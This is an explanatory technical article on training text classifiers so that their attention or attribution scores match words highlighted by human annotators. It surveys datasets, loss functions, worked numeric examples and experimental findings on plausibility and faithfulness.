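# Training text models to match human explanations: attention and attribution methods

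## What does it mean to train a model toward a human explanation?

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, for example *positive* or *negative* to a film review. Developers usually train one on texts paired with their correct labels, but these pairs contain no information about why a label is correct. Training a model toward a human explanation adds some of that information. People mark the words that justify each label, and the training procedure penalises the model both for wrong labels and for any gap between the words people marked and the words the model appears to use. Researchers call this explanation regularisation. In language processing, they have often inferred which words a model appears to use from its attention weights, which are numbers that a modern network computes while making a prediction. Explanation regularisation that uses attention weights is called attention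 supervision. The main hope is that a model that uses the right words will also do better on out-of-domain data, meaning texts from another source or on another topic.

### A right label for a bad reason

Suppose an invented film review, labeled negative, reads, "Dan Marlow plays a detective again. The pacing is miserable and the jokes are tedious." In the training data, the actor's name and the word "tedious" always appear together, and only in negative reviews. A simple classifier adds up one weight per word and labels the review negative when the total is below zero. The total is −3 whether the classifier puts a weight of −3 on "tedious" or on "Marlow", as long as every other word has a weight of 0.

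Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number computed from the model's output and the correct label. Since the two classifiers give the same output on every training review, they have the same loss, and more reviews of this kind won't distinguish them. The usual preference for small weights does not help, because it favours −1.5 on each word. The classifiers differ only when one word appears without the other, for example in a review of Marlow's first good film. Few test reviews from the same source will be like this, so a high test score is weak evidence that the classifier has learnt what a reader would want it to.

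The actor's name is a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but is not a reason for it. Real models also rely on such features, and Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) give two examples in *e-SNLI*. In the first, a classifier distinguished documents on Christianity from documents on atheism with 94% accuracy by relying on words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". The second concerns SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. A model that received only the hypothesis got 67% of the labels right, even though the label depends on both sentences. It could do this by using words like "nobody" and "sleeping", which occur mostly in contradictions.

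### The first rationales

The idea of asking annotators for their reasons goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They described a credit assignment problem, in which many features of a text could be responsible for its label and a learner needs a lot of data to find out which ones are. So they had annotators highlight the phrases in a film review that would persuade someone to see the film or to stay away. In their sense, a human rationale is the set of words a person marked as the reason for a text's label. In the Marlow review, it would be something like "miserable" and "tedious".

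Their classifier was a support vector machine, which here amounts to the word-adding classifier above with a demand that every training review clear zero by a margin. For each highlighted phrase they made a contrast example, the same review with that phrase deleted, and added a constraint:

y (w · x − w · v) ≥ μ

Here x lists which words occur in the review, v lists which occur in the contrast example, w holds the weights, y is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and μ is the required drop. Training allows a smaller drop but penalizes it. The classifier has to become less sure when the evidence is removed. The classifier that uses only Marlow's name fails because its total stays at −3 when "tedious" is removed. The classifier with −1.5 on each word passes for any μ up to 1.5. The constraint therefore makes the classifier use the marked words but doesn't stop it from using unmarked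 ones too.

With 1,600 training reviews, adding rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. With rationales on only half of those reviews, accuracy still reached 91.7%. Most annotators took about twice as long to label a review and highlight rationales as to only label it. The gain amounts to about seven of the 200 test reviews, but it was statistically significant in a permutation test. Training on the highlighted phrases alone did worse than training on the reviews with those phrases removed, which suggests that rationales can guide training but can't replace the full text. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, then built a statistical model of how an annotator who knows the right weights would choose what to highlight.

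### Attribution, plausibility and faithfulness

In a classifier that adds up word weights, a word's weight shows what it contributes. In a neural network, a word's influence runs through millions of parameters and depends on the words around it, so researchers have to choose a method for computing attribution scores, which are numbers that represent how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. Gradient methods measure how much the output changes when the numbers representing a word change slightly. LIME, a popular alternative, runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results. Attention weights are another candidate for attribution scores.

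These methods pick out very different words. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compared the top 10% of words picked out by each of seven methods in a sentiment task. Random picks would overlap by 10%. Attention and LIME overlapped by 15%, and only one pair of methods overlapped by more than 30%.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urge researchers to distinguish plausibility from faithfulness when judging a set of scores. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in work on rationales means how closely the scores agree with the words people marked. Faithfulness is how accurately the scores reflect what the model used. For the classifier that relies on Marlow's name, an explanation that highlights "miserable" and "tedious" is plausible but unfaithful, while one that highlights "Marlow" is faithful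 but would seem absurd to any reader. No attribution method can explain this classifier both plausibly and faithfully, because the fault is in the classifier. Only changing the model can make such an explanation possible, which is the reason to use explanations in training. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger of confusing the two standards with a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may leave the judge worse off than no explanation.

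Plausibility is easy to measure, given rationales to compare with. For faithfulness, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, use two deletion tests:

- comprehensiveness = probability of the predicted label on the full text − its probability with the top-scoring words deleted
- sufficiency = probability on the full text − probability on the top-scoring words alone

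A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Under the standard conversion, a total of −3 gives "negative" a probability of 0.95, and a total of 0 gives it 0.50. For the name-only classifier, deleting "miserable" and "tedious" leaves the probability at 0.95, so the plausible explanation has a comprehensiveness of 0. Deleting "Marlow" lowers the probability to 0.50, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.45.

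Something similar happens with real networks. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, gradients and LIME as explanations of the same model on film reviews. Attention agreed best with human rationales (0.417 on a measure of ranking quality, against 0.385 for gradients and 0.280 for LIME) but had the lowest comprehensiveness (0.129, against 0.142 for gradients and 0.187 for LIME). The three hardly differed on sufficiency. Such figures should be read with caution. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) point out in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* that deleting words leaves broken sentences, on which a model may behave erratically. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because every test is a proxy with its own assumptions.

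### How attention works

A language network first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector, a list of numbers. Attention is a three-step operation by which one position in the text takes in information from the others.

First the network computes a score for every position. From the position that is doing the drawing it derives a vector called the query, from each position on offer a vector called the key, and the score is the product of the two, scaled by a constant. A high score means a good match. Next, a function called softmax turns the scores s into attention weights α:

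αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

If "Marlow", "is" and "tedious" have scores of 2, 0 and 1, their weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Finally, the network derives a third vector, the value, from each position and adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. The position that started the operation now holds this sum, which draws mostly on "Marlow".

A network does this many times over. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry out the same three steps side by side with different parameters, and the next layer starts from the blends of the layer below. BERT, an encoder that many of the experiments use, has in its base version 12 layers of 12 heads. A text of n tokens therefore produces 144 square tables of weights, each n by n. (In an encoder every token can attend to every other; in a decoder such as GPT a token can attend only to itself and to earlier ones.)

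Reducing the 144 tables to one number per word requires choosing which weights to use and how to combine them. The usual method uses the row for the [CLS] token, an extra position that BERT and many other encoders add at the start of the text and from which the classifier predicts the label. In each table, this row holds the weight [CLS] gives each word. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes the row from a chosen layer and head, or alternatively averages the rows of all tokens. Pruthi and colleagues average the [CLS] row over the heads in the last layer.

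This row looked like a ready-made attribution. It has one positive number per word, and the numbers sum to 1, so they can be read as shares of a fixed total. A human rationale can take the same form, with two marked words becoming 0.5 each and all other words 0. Because the total is fixed, the weight on a marked word can rise only if the weight at some other position falls, which the support vector machine's constraint never required. The weights are differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small change in any parameter would alter them, as gradient-based training requires. They also need no extra computation, since the network produces them anyway, whereas LIME needs a batch of additional predictions for each text.

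The [CLS] row includes a weight for the [CLS] token itself, so the weights on the words sum to less than 1, and softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0. A more serious problem is that the vector at the position of "tedious" in an upper layer already combines information from the whole sentence. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether a weight on that position shows reliance on the word.

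### The joint objective

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, write the general form of the training goal as a sum:

total loss = label loss + λ × explanation loss

The label loss is the ordinary training loss, which grows as the probability of the correct label falls. The explanation loss measures how far the model's attribution scores are from a reference signal. The developer chooses the strength λ, which must be at least 0; setting it to 0 gives ordinary training. The reference signal is used only during training, so the finished model needs only the text.

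Suppose a network labels the Marlow review correctly with weights of 0.60 on "Marlow", 0.10 each on "miserable" and "tedious", and 0.20 on the rest. The target is 0.5 on each of the two marked words, so the absolute differences add up to 0.60 + 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 1.60. For a second network with 0.45 on each marked word, 0.05 on the name and 0.05 on the rest, the sum is 0.20. If both assign the same probability to "negative", their label losses are equal, but the first network has a higher total loss. That difference reflects only their scores, however, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that a model may learn to produce human-looking scores while still relying on other words.

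The formula leaves three things open: the reference signal, the guided attribution (the method whose scores enter the loss), and the distance between scores and reference. The guided attribution has to be differentiable and take little time and memory. Besides attention, some researchers use gradients. For the distance, Ferreira and colleagues use the mean absolute difference, Pruthi and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one set of shares departs from another), and Kamp and colleagues use binary cross-entropy, which treats each word as a separate yes-or-no question.

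### Where the reference signal comes from

Highlighted words are the most direct source of a training target, since they already mark positions in the text. Free-text reasons need converting, which a developer can do by keeping only the input words that also appear in the written reason. This works tolerably for e-SNLI because Camburu and colleagues required annotators to reuse at least half of their highlighted words, with the same spelling, in their reasons. Converting structured annotations to a list of marked words loses information. In the question-answering data that Pruthi and colleagues used, for example, annotators had linked each phrase of a question to the passage phrase that refers to the same thing, and the conversion removes those links.

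Eye-tracking records how long people look at each word while they simply read. Zaidan and colleagues already mentioned it as a way to collect rationales passively. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) describes a sentiment classifier with a second task, predicting eye-tracking values, and reports that this raised the attention on words such as "best" and "television". Of these two words, only "best" is a reason for a positive label. People look at "television" too because gaze reflects reading in general, and weighing reasons is only part of reading.

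Rules can replace annotators. A developer can list words that should or should not count towards a prediction. For example, hate-speech classifiers tend to flag harmless posts for words like "gay" or "muslim", so a developer can give those words a target score of 0. Labels made for another purpose can also be used. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of film-review snippets, has sentiment labels on individual phrases, and a simple procedure turns these into rationales. The reference can also be the attribution scores of another model, usually called the teacher. This requires no human effort, but whether the result still counts as a human explanation depends on what the teacher was trained on.

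### The main rationale datasets

Three datasets appear throughout this literature. The shares of marked words in the table come from DeYoung and colleagues for Movies and from Kamp and colleagues for the other two.

| Dataset | Texts and labels | Size | Who marked the words | Share marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | film reviews: positive, negative | 2,000 reviews | one annotator for 1,800 of them | 9% |
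| e-SNLI | sentence pairs: entailment, contradiction, neutral | about 569,000 pairs | one worker per training pair, three per validation or test pair | 21% |
| HateXplain | social media posts: hateful, offensive, normal | 20,148 posts | two or three workers per hateful or offensive post | 19% |

Movies is the collection that Zaidan and colleagues annotated. It contains only reviews with fairly high or fairly low ratings. The guidelines told annotators not to go out of their way to mark everything, and they left much of the evidence unmarked. When DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark all the evidence in some of the reviews, the marked share rose from 9% to 19%. An explanation loss that counts every unmarked word as irrelevant will therefore penalize a model for using valid evidence. Highlights can also include spurious features. One of the sample rationales in the guidelines contains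 the words "when a film makes watching Eddie Murphy a tedious experience", so a model trained to match it is trained to treat an actor's name as evidence.

For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues gave 6,325 crowd workers pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, with their labels. Workers highlighted the words they considered essential to the label, then wrote a reason for it. They had to highlight at least one word in the premise for entailment and at least one in each sentence for contradiction, but could highlight only the hypothesis for neutral pairs. The highlights for neutral pairs, one of the three labels, therefore never include the premise, however much the label depends on it. Camburu and colleagues also checked a sample of 1,000 written reasons and found an error rate of just under 10% overall and almost 20% for entailment, where workers often gave only one of several arguments.

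For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected posts from Twitter and Gab, a social network. They tried out 621 annotators and kept 253. Three of them labelled each post, and the majority determined its label, except for 919 posts on which all three differed. For posts labelled hateful or offensive, annotators then highlighted the words that justified the label, about 5.5 per post. Normal posts have no highlights because they have no such label to justify, so well over a third of the data has no human explanation to train toward. For these posts, Mathew and colleagues use a target that weights every word equally.

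HateXplain has the weakest agreement of the three. Muscato and colleagues put it at 0.42 for labels and 0.49 for rationales, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A developer who wants a single rationale per post must decide whether to keep the words most annotators marked, the words any of them marked, or a graded score, and each rule produces a different target from the same highlights. The labels are also open to doubt. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports on a model that got 597 of 1,922 test posts wrong by the official labels. Two researchers reviewed these posts and judged 335 of them problematic. They looked only at posts where the model and the label disagreed, which may have inclined them to side with the model. Even so, a good part of the error measured on this dataset may be due to mistakes in the dataset itself.

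## How is a model's attention trained to match the words people highlight?

To apply the joint objective to attention, a developer has to turn the highlighted words into target weights, choose which of the network's many attention weights to compare with them, and decide how to measure the difference and how strongly to penalize it. An invented review, "The plot was dreadfully boring", will illustrate each step. Its label is negative, and an annotator has highlighted "dreadfully boring".

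### Turning the highlight into a target

The usual target splits the total weight of 1 evenly among the marked words. With d marked words, the target t is

tⱼ = 1/d if word j is marked, and 0 otherwise

so the review's target is 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, used this rule. For texts that had nothing to mark they gave every word the same share, as Mathew and colleagues later did for normal posts. The alternative is to leave the penalty out for such texts. Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), the hate-speech method in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, does this.

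An even split treats all marked words as equally important. Annotators often mark whole phrases, so a preposition can get the same share as the word that expresses the judgement. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, the annotator marked "dissatisfaction over", and half of the target goes to "over". *Beyond Topical Similarity* (Vargas, Valem and colleagues, 2026) instead weights the marked words by part of speech. Nouns and verbs count 1.0, adjectives 0.9, adverbs 0.8, prepositions 0.3 and punctuation 0. Under this rule, "dissatisfaction" would get 0.77 of the target and "over" 0.23.

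With several annotators, the target can also be graded. Mathew and colleagues average the highlights for each word and pass the averages through a softmax. Suppose a five-word text ends in "dreadfully boring", and two of three annotators mark "dreadfully" while all three mark "boring". The averages are 0, 0, 0, 0.67 and 1, and the target is 0.13, 0.13, 0.13, 0.25 and 0.35. This target preserves the disagreement between annotators, but it puts 39% of its weight on words that nobody marked. Dividing the averages by a small constant, called the temperature, before the softmax reduces that share. SRA instead keeps a token if at least half of the annotators who highlighted anything marked it.

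Since a token can be a piece of a word, the developer has to convert highlighted words into highlighted tokens. The tokenizer, the program that splits the text, can output which characters each token covers, and the developer marks every token that falls inside a highlight. Suppose someone highlights "dreadfully" and "boring", and the tokenizer splits "dreadfully" into "dreadful" and "ly". Dividing the attention evenly among the three tokens gives each 0.33, so "dreadfully" gets twice the share of "boring". Giving "dreadful" and "ly" 0.25 each and "boring" 0.5 would keep the two words equal. The choice matters most for rare words, because tokenizers split those most often.

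### Three things called attention

Researchers use the word "attention" for quite different objects, and a penalty has different effects depending on which of them it applies to.

One option is to train the attention weights inside the encoder's own heads, usually the [CLS] row. Vargas and colleagues average this row over all heads in the last layer. SRA uses a single head in layer 8, after tests on layers 6 to 11 showed little difference between heads. These weights help produce the prediction, but a penalty on one head does not constrain the other 143 heads in BERT's base version, which can still draw on any word.

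*X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026), a study of hate speech in Telugu, Hindi and English, computes a separate set of scores. It multiplies the encoder's vector for each token by the one for [CLS] and passes the products through a softmax. In the paper's equations, these scores are used only in the penalty. The penalty makes the vectors of marked words line up more closely with the [CLS] vector. This may or may not change how much [CLS] draws from those words.

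A third object is a pooling layer, which adds up the token vectors into one vector for the whole text, with one weight per token. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, use one in a system that detects moral themes such as care and loyalty in online posts. It is built on Llama 3.1, a decoder with 8 billion parameters. They first train a selector to predict, token by token, whether a person would mark it. The pooling weights are then

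a = (1 − α) a_base + α a_rationale

where a_base is the encoder's attention, a_rationale comes from the selector, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns. No penalty compares attention with the highlights here. The highlights train the selector, and the selector's output goes straight into the vector from which the system predicts.

### Choosing the distance

Suppose the chosen weights for the review are 0.10, 0.40, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, so that "plot" has the most attention. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target is

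KL(t, α) = Σⱼ tⱼ ln(tⱼ / αⱼ)

where α now stands for the attention weights. Words with a target of 0 contribute nothing to the sum, which leaves 0.5 ln(0.5/0.15) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.25) = 0.60 + 0.35 = 0.95. The order of the two arguments matters. With attention first, the formula would divide by the zeros in the target, and the result would be infinite.

Training works on the scores s that go into the softmax. Because ln αⱼ equals sⱼ minus a term that is the same for every word, and the target sums to 1, the derivative for a single head is very simple:

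∂KL/∂sⱼ = αⱼ − tⱼ

This gives 0.10, 0.40, 0.10, −0.35 and −0.25 for the five words. Gradient descent moves each score in the opposite direction, so the score of "plot" falls the most and the score of "dreadfully" rises the most. The divergence has no terms for the unmarked words, but their weights have to fall as the marked words' weights rise because the total is fixed.

The cross-entropy, −Σⱼ tⱼ ln αⱼ, is 1.64 for this review. It exceeds the KL divergence by 0.69, which depends only on the target, so both have the same gradient and train the model in the same way. Rehman and colleagues use cross-entropy with a target of 1 for each marked word instead of a share. This doubles the penalty for this review and, in general, gives texts with long highlights more weight than texts with short ones.

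The absolute differences add up to 1.20, but this distance behaves less well. Its gradient on a word's score is proportional to the word's current weight, so the score of a marked word with almost no weight hardly moves. In the example, it pushes the score of "boring" up harder than that of "dreadfully" (0.30 against 0.18), although "dreadfully" is further from its target. The sum would also stay at 1.20 however the two words split their combined weight of 0.40.

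SRA uses the squared error between the attention weights and a mask with a 1 for every marked token and a 0 for every other token. If two tokens are marked, the error never falls to zero, because the weights sum to at most 1 and cannot both reach 1. The error is smallest when each marked token has a weight of 0.5 and every other token has 0, so the mask has the same optimum as a target that splits the weight evenly between the marked tokens.

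Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, report that direct supervision of softmax weights did not work in their networks. They instead put each score through a sigmoid, a function that turns any single number into a value between 0 and 1, and penalise a lack of overlap with the highlight:

overlap = Σⱼ bⱼmⱼ / (Σⱼ bⱼ + Σⱼ mⱼ − Σⱼ bⱼmⱼ)

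Here b holds the sigmoid values, and m is 1 for marked words and 0 for the rest. Values of 0.9 on the two marked words and 0.1 on the other three give an overlap of 0.78. Sigmoid values don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the values for all the marked words can approach 1. Nguyen and colleagues chose this measure because most words in a text are unmarked and would dominate a more standard loss. The model still uses the softmax weights to make its prediction.

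### Setting the strength

If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.7, the label loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.36. With λ = 0.5, the joint loss is 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.83. The penalty's gradient on each score is half the value given above.

λ has no standard value. Zhong and colleagues kept 0.3, the first value they tried, while *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (2019) reports a tuned value of 4, although both use the same even split and KL divergence. Values for different distances are not comparable. SRA's strength of 10, for example, is less extreme than it looks because it multiplies a squared error averaged over all tokens, which is small.

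| Work | Weights trained | Target | Distance | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | attention layer on a recurrent network | even split | KL divergence | 0.3 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | attention layer on a recurrent network, through a sigmoid | 0/1 mask | lack of overlap | up to 0.1 |
| *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* | [CLS] row of one BERT head | 0/1 mask | squared error | 10 |
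| Rehman and colleagues | products of token and [CLS] vectors | 0/1 mask | cross-entropy | 0.3, with 0.7 on the label loss |
| Vargas and colleagues | last-layer [CLS] row, averaged over heads | split by part of speech | KL divergence | 0.01 or 0.05 |
| Fu and Rizoiu | selector that feeds a pooling layer | 0/1 mask | binary cross-entropy | selector trained beforehand |

The first five designs use the highlights only in the penalty, so the finished model doesn't need them. Fu and Rizoiu's selector stays in the network and predicts the highlight for each new text.

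### The experiments of 2019

Zhong and colleagues worked on identifying what one party in a sentence feels about, or does to, another, which is harder than ordinary sentiment analysis. In "I respect my collaborator", the annotator marks "respect". Their recurrent network read the sentence word by word and had a single attention layer on top. The classifier received only the weighted sum from that layer, so it was fairly clear which attention to supervise.

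Zhong and colleagues used two collections: MPQA, which labels attitudes as positive, neutral or negative, and GFBF, which labels whether one thing is good or bad for another. Attention supervision raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA and from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF. When the network also had to decide whether two parties had any relation, F-scores (which balance missed cases against false alarms) rose by about five points on both. They also tried making the network predict the marked words as a second task, but this reached only 63.0% on MPQA and 85.1% on GFBF, even though they had tuned its strength more carefully. The highlights seem to have been more useful in the layer that the classifier depended on.

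They then checked whether attention pointed to the words the network used. They masked each word in turn to find the one whose masking lowered the network's confidence most, then counted down from the word with the most attention until they reached it. On GFBF, supervising attention reduced the count from about eight words to about two. Unsupervised attention had done worse than random on that dataset. In a sentence saying that socialized medicine will hurt Medicare, for example, attention was highest on "Medicare" before supervision and on "hurt" afterward.

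On MPQA the same training left the count at about 17, which is again worse than random. Crowd workers still preferred the trained weights as explanations in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained ones in 18.0%, with the rest tied. Supervision therefore made attention more plausible here without making it faithful. Zhong and colleagues suspect this is because the highlights are longer in MPQA, where they average more than four words, than in GFBF, where they average fewer than two. Splitting attention evenly over a long phrase would force some of it onto words the network doesn't need. They did not test this by shortening the MPQA highlights.

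Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, had people compare the explanations of two models trained on Movies. Both models used a 2016 design by Zhang, Marshall and Wallace that weights whole sentences. The unsupervised model learned its sentence weights without human highlights, while the supervised one weighted each sentence by the predicted probability that a person would mark it. Workers saw two copies of a review with its label, each with one model's top three sentences highlighted, and chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label. On the 166 test reviews that both models classified correctly, workers preferred the supervised model's highlights 43% of the time and the unsupervised model's 20% of the time, and rated them equal otherwise. The unsupervised model tended to pick sentences about the plot, while the supervised one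 picked verdicts such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking".

Accuracy was 90.0% with supervision and 88.5% without, a difference of three reviews out of 200. Those figures come from the best of several runs of each model, so the small difference is weak evidence of any gain. The workers' preference is better supported, but they judged only how well a highlight supported a label they had already been given. In the few reviews that both models got wrong, Strout and colleagues found that the supervised model tended to highlight sentences that supported its wrong label, which is little help to someone trying to catch errors. The unsupervised model more often highlighted sentences that supported the right label.

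### From one attention layer to many heads

Since then most researchers have moved to pretrained encoders with many layers and heads, and it was not obvious that the method would still work. Nguyen and colleagues give a reason for doubt, although they used recurrent networks. They compared one, three and five layers below the attention layer on e-SNLI, HateXplain and a set of restaurant reviews. With more layers, classification improved but attention agreed less with human highlights, whichever penalty they used. They suggest that each position in a deep network already contains so much information about the sentence that the attention layer can no longer distinguish between the words. In preliminary tests on BERT-like models, they found no single layer or head that gave plausible explanations.

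SRA shows that a BERT attention head can at least learn to match the words people highlight. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* reports results on HateXplain for a range of penalty strengths. The main measure, which reflects how often the high-attention words and the marked words overlap by more than half, rose from 0.02 without the penalty to 0.54 at a strength of 10. At that strength, people had marked 94% of the tokens the head picked out, and the head found 58% of all marked tokens. Classification performance hardly changed at any strength.

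It is less clear that the model's predictions came to depend more on the words its attention scored highest. Comprehensiveness, the effect of deleting those words, was 0.417 with supervision and 0.447 in the published results for BERT without it. In a parallel experiment on Portuguese comments, it was 0.454, compared with 0.909 for LIME's explanations of the same type of encoder. Even the gain in plausibility depends on the measure. SRA scored 0.753 and the published BERT 0.778 on a measure that considers only how well attention ranks the words.

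One of the paper's examples is consistent with this. A post labelled normal used a reclaimed slur in a friendly way. The trained head put 99% of its attention on the two pieces of the slur, and the model correctly labelled the post normal. The penalty had never applied to normal posts, so the head had only learnt what people mark in hateful and offensive ones. It attended to the same kind of word here, even though the slur could hardly be the reason for the normal label.

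Rehman and colleagues provide better evidence of a change in the model itself, because they also explained their models with LIME, which does not use the supervised scores. They trained two encoders on each of the three languages, with and without human highlights. Highlights raised accuracy in all six comparisons, by between 0.6 and 5.3 percentage points. The comprehensiveness of LIME's explanations also rose in all six, for example from 0.65 to 0.74 for one encoder in English, apparently because the models depended more on a few words. However, the paper gives one figure per model and no spread across runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

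Fu and Rizoiu's results are also favourable. When they removed the human highlights from training, the overlap score fell from 0.62 to 0.14, and comprehensiveness fell from 0.25 to 0.04. High comprehensiveness is to be expected in this design, since the selector's weights help form the vector that the prediction comes from. Classification scores fell by 0 to 7 points across their evaluations, with the largest drop on a set of only 132 short scenarios.

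Vargas and colleagues found that the attention penalty made retrieval worse. Given a question about a treatment, their system searches reports of clinical trials and should rank the passage that contains the answer above the others. They combined the penalty with a new way of choosing misleading passages to train against, and the improvement in retrieval came from the new passages. The system placed 74.4% of the relevant passages in its top ten without the penalty, 73.5% with it at λ = 0.01, and 71.1% at λ = 0.05. However, the penalty lowered sufficiency, where lower is better, from 0.21 to 0.09.

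Token-level agreement with the human highlights barely rose, from 0.524 to 0.528. This may be because Vargas and colleagues pass the attention weights through a second softmax before comparing them with the target. The weights already lie between 0 and 1, so after the second softmax no token can have more than e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of another. For the one-line review, the second softmax turns 0.10, 0.40, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 into 0.18, 0.24, 0.18, 0.19, 0.21. In a passage of 128 tokens, even a token with all the attention would end up with a weight of about 0.02. The resulting weights can never get close to the target, and the penalty barely distinguishes good attention weights from bad ones.

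### The cost of highlights

Highlighting takes annotators extra time, and reaching good agreement takes even more. Rehman and colleagues' annotators reached only moderate to substantial agreement at first and had to mark the data again after further guidance. A developer could instead spend the same money on more labelled texts.

Zhong and colleagues tested how many highlights are necessary. They kept all the labels but applied the attention penalty to only a random sample of the labelled relations, scaling it up to keep its total size the same. With 100 highlights on MPQA, 4% of those available, the F-score rose by about 2.5 points, roughly half of the full gain. Each further batch added less. On GFBF, 100 highlights were enough to cut the number of words a reader has to check to about two. Highlights complement labels but can't make up for a lack of them, since a network trained on just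 200 examples with all their highlights did worse than one trained on all the examples with 50 to 100 highlights.

Zhong and colleagues' network, however, started with little information about the language beyond individual words. A pretrained encoder already contains a lot of information about which words express a judgement, so the first hundred highlights may add less.

Rules can replace some of the annotation. Nguyen and colleagues built attention targets for e-SNLI from nouns, verbs and adjectives, which make up 73% of the words people marked in that dataset. They weighted each word by its similarity to the words in the other sentence, which requires no highlights. This made attention more plausible without hurting classification, whereas training on the human highlights lowered performance, a loss they attribute to the annotation instructions. For restaurant reviews and HateXplain,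 they weighted words by how often annotators had marked them, so these targets still require annotation. On restaurant reviews, the targets led to more plausible attention than the highlights themselves. On HateXplain they had little effect, because the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another, which a list of words cannot capture.

Collecting highlights is also easier to justify on some tasks than on others. With pretrained models, Kamp and colleagues found that attention supervision improved the average score on only 6 to 8 of 14 tasks, depending on the model. Much of Zhong and colleagues' gain came from the first hundred highlights, so a developer can mark a small sample first and mark the rest only if the scores improve.

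## Should attention copy the human signal or a translation of it?

Training a network to split its attention over the words a person marked assumes that its attention should look like the person's highlight. In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) argue that it shouldn't, and that highlights need a learned translation before they can guide attention well. The same issue applies to eye-tracking data, because reading times are even further from a stated reason than highlights are.

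### The case against copying

Bao and colleagues give three reasons not to copy human highlights directly. Each word is either highlighted or not, whereas attention is graded. Annotators differ in what they mark. They also highlight without a particular network in mind, whereas attention weights develop together with the rest of one network.

In one of their hotel reviews, the highlight for cleanliness is "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean and so was bathroom". Splitting the weight evenly gives each of the twelve words 0.083, whereas their method puts most of it on "clean", "cleanest", "rooms" and "bathroom".

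To measure how much accuracy is lost by copying human highlights, Bao and colleagues compared them with attention learned from plentiful labels. They trained classifiers on between 14,472 and 150,098 labelled reviews for each of three aspects of hotels (location, cleanliness and service), and called these classifiers' attention weights oracle attention. They then trained new classifiers of the same design on only 200 labelled reviews per aspect, with a penalty for attention that departed from a target. Average accuracy was 89.98% with oracle attention as the target and 85.22% with human highlights, which was only 0.3 points above the 84.91% reached with no attention penalty.

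The comparison doesn't show which of the three reasons is responsible. Oracle attention also carries information from thousands of extra labels, such as which words usually decide a rating for location, that highlights on 200 reviews can't fully contain. Converting the oracle attention into yes-or-no marks and measuring how much accuracy falls would test the yes-or-no objection separately, but Bao and colleagues don't report doing this.

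### How the translation works

Oracle attention isn't available for a new task because it requires the labels that the task lacks. Bao and colleagues therefore use source tasks with many labels to learn how attention relates to highlights, then apply that relationship to a target task with few labels. In their main experiment, the source tasks are predicting ratings of a beer's look, aroma and palate, with 30,000 to 43,000 training reviews each. The target tasks are the three hotel aspects.

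The method starts with a recurrent network that learns to predict the beer ratings. The three tasks share an encoder, but each has its own attention layer. The weights in these layers serve as examples of good attention.

A map learnt on vectors specific to beer reviews would not work on hotel reviews, so the method also has to represent both in the same way. It applies a linear transformation to each word's vector and penalises the Wasserstein distance between the beer vectors and the hotel vectors. A small extra network estimates this distance, which is roughly how far the points in one set would have to move to match the other. The penalty uses only the vectors for the first and last words of each review, which hold information about the whole text because the encoder reads in both directions. The encoder also learns to predict words from their context in both kinds of review, which needs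 no hotel labels.

The map from rationale to attention takes three inputs for each word: the transformed vector, whether the word is marked, and how often that word is part of a rationale in the task as a whole. It outputs attention weights α̂, and training pulls them toward the weights α of the beer classifier with the loss

max(0, 1 − cos(α, α̂) − 0.1)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional and 0 when they have no words in common. Because of the 0.1, a small mismatch is not penalized. Marking so many beer reviews by hand would be too expensive, so a program chooses their rationales by looking for a short set of words from which a classifier can still predict the rating. The map therefore learns from machine-made highlights but later has to work on human ones.

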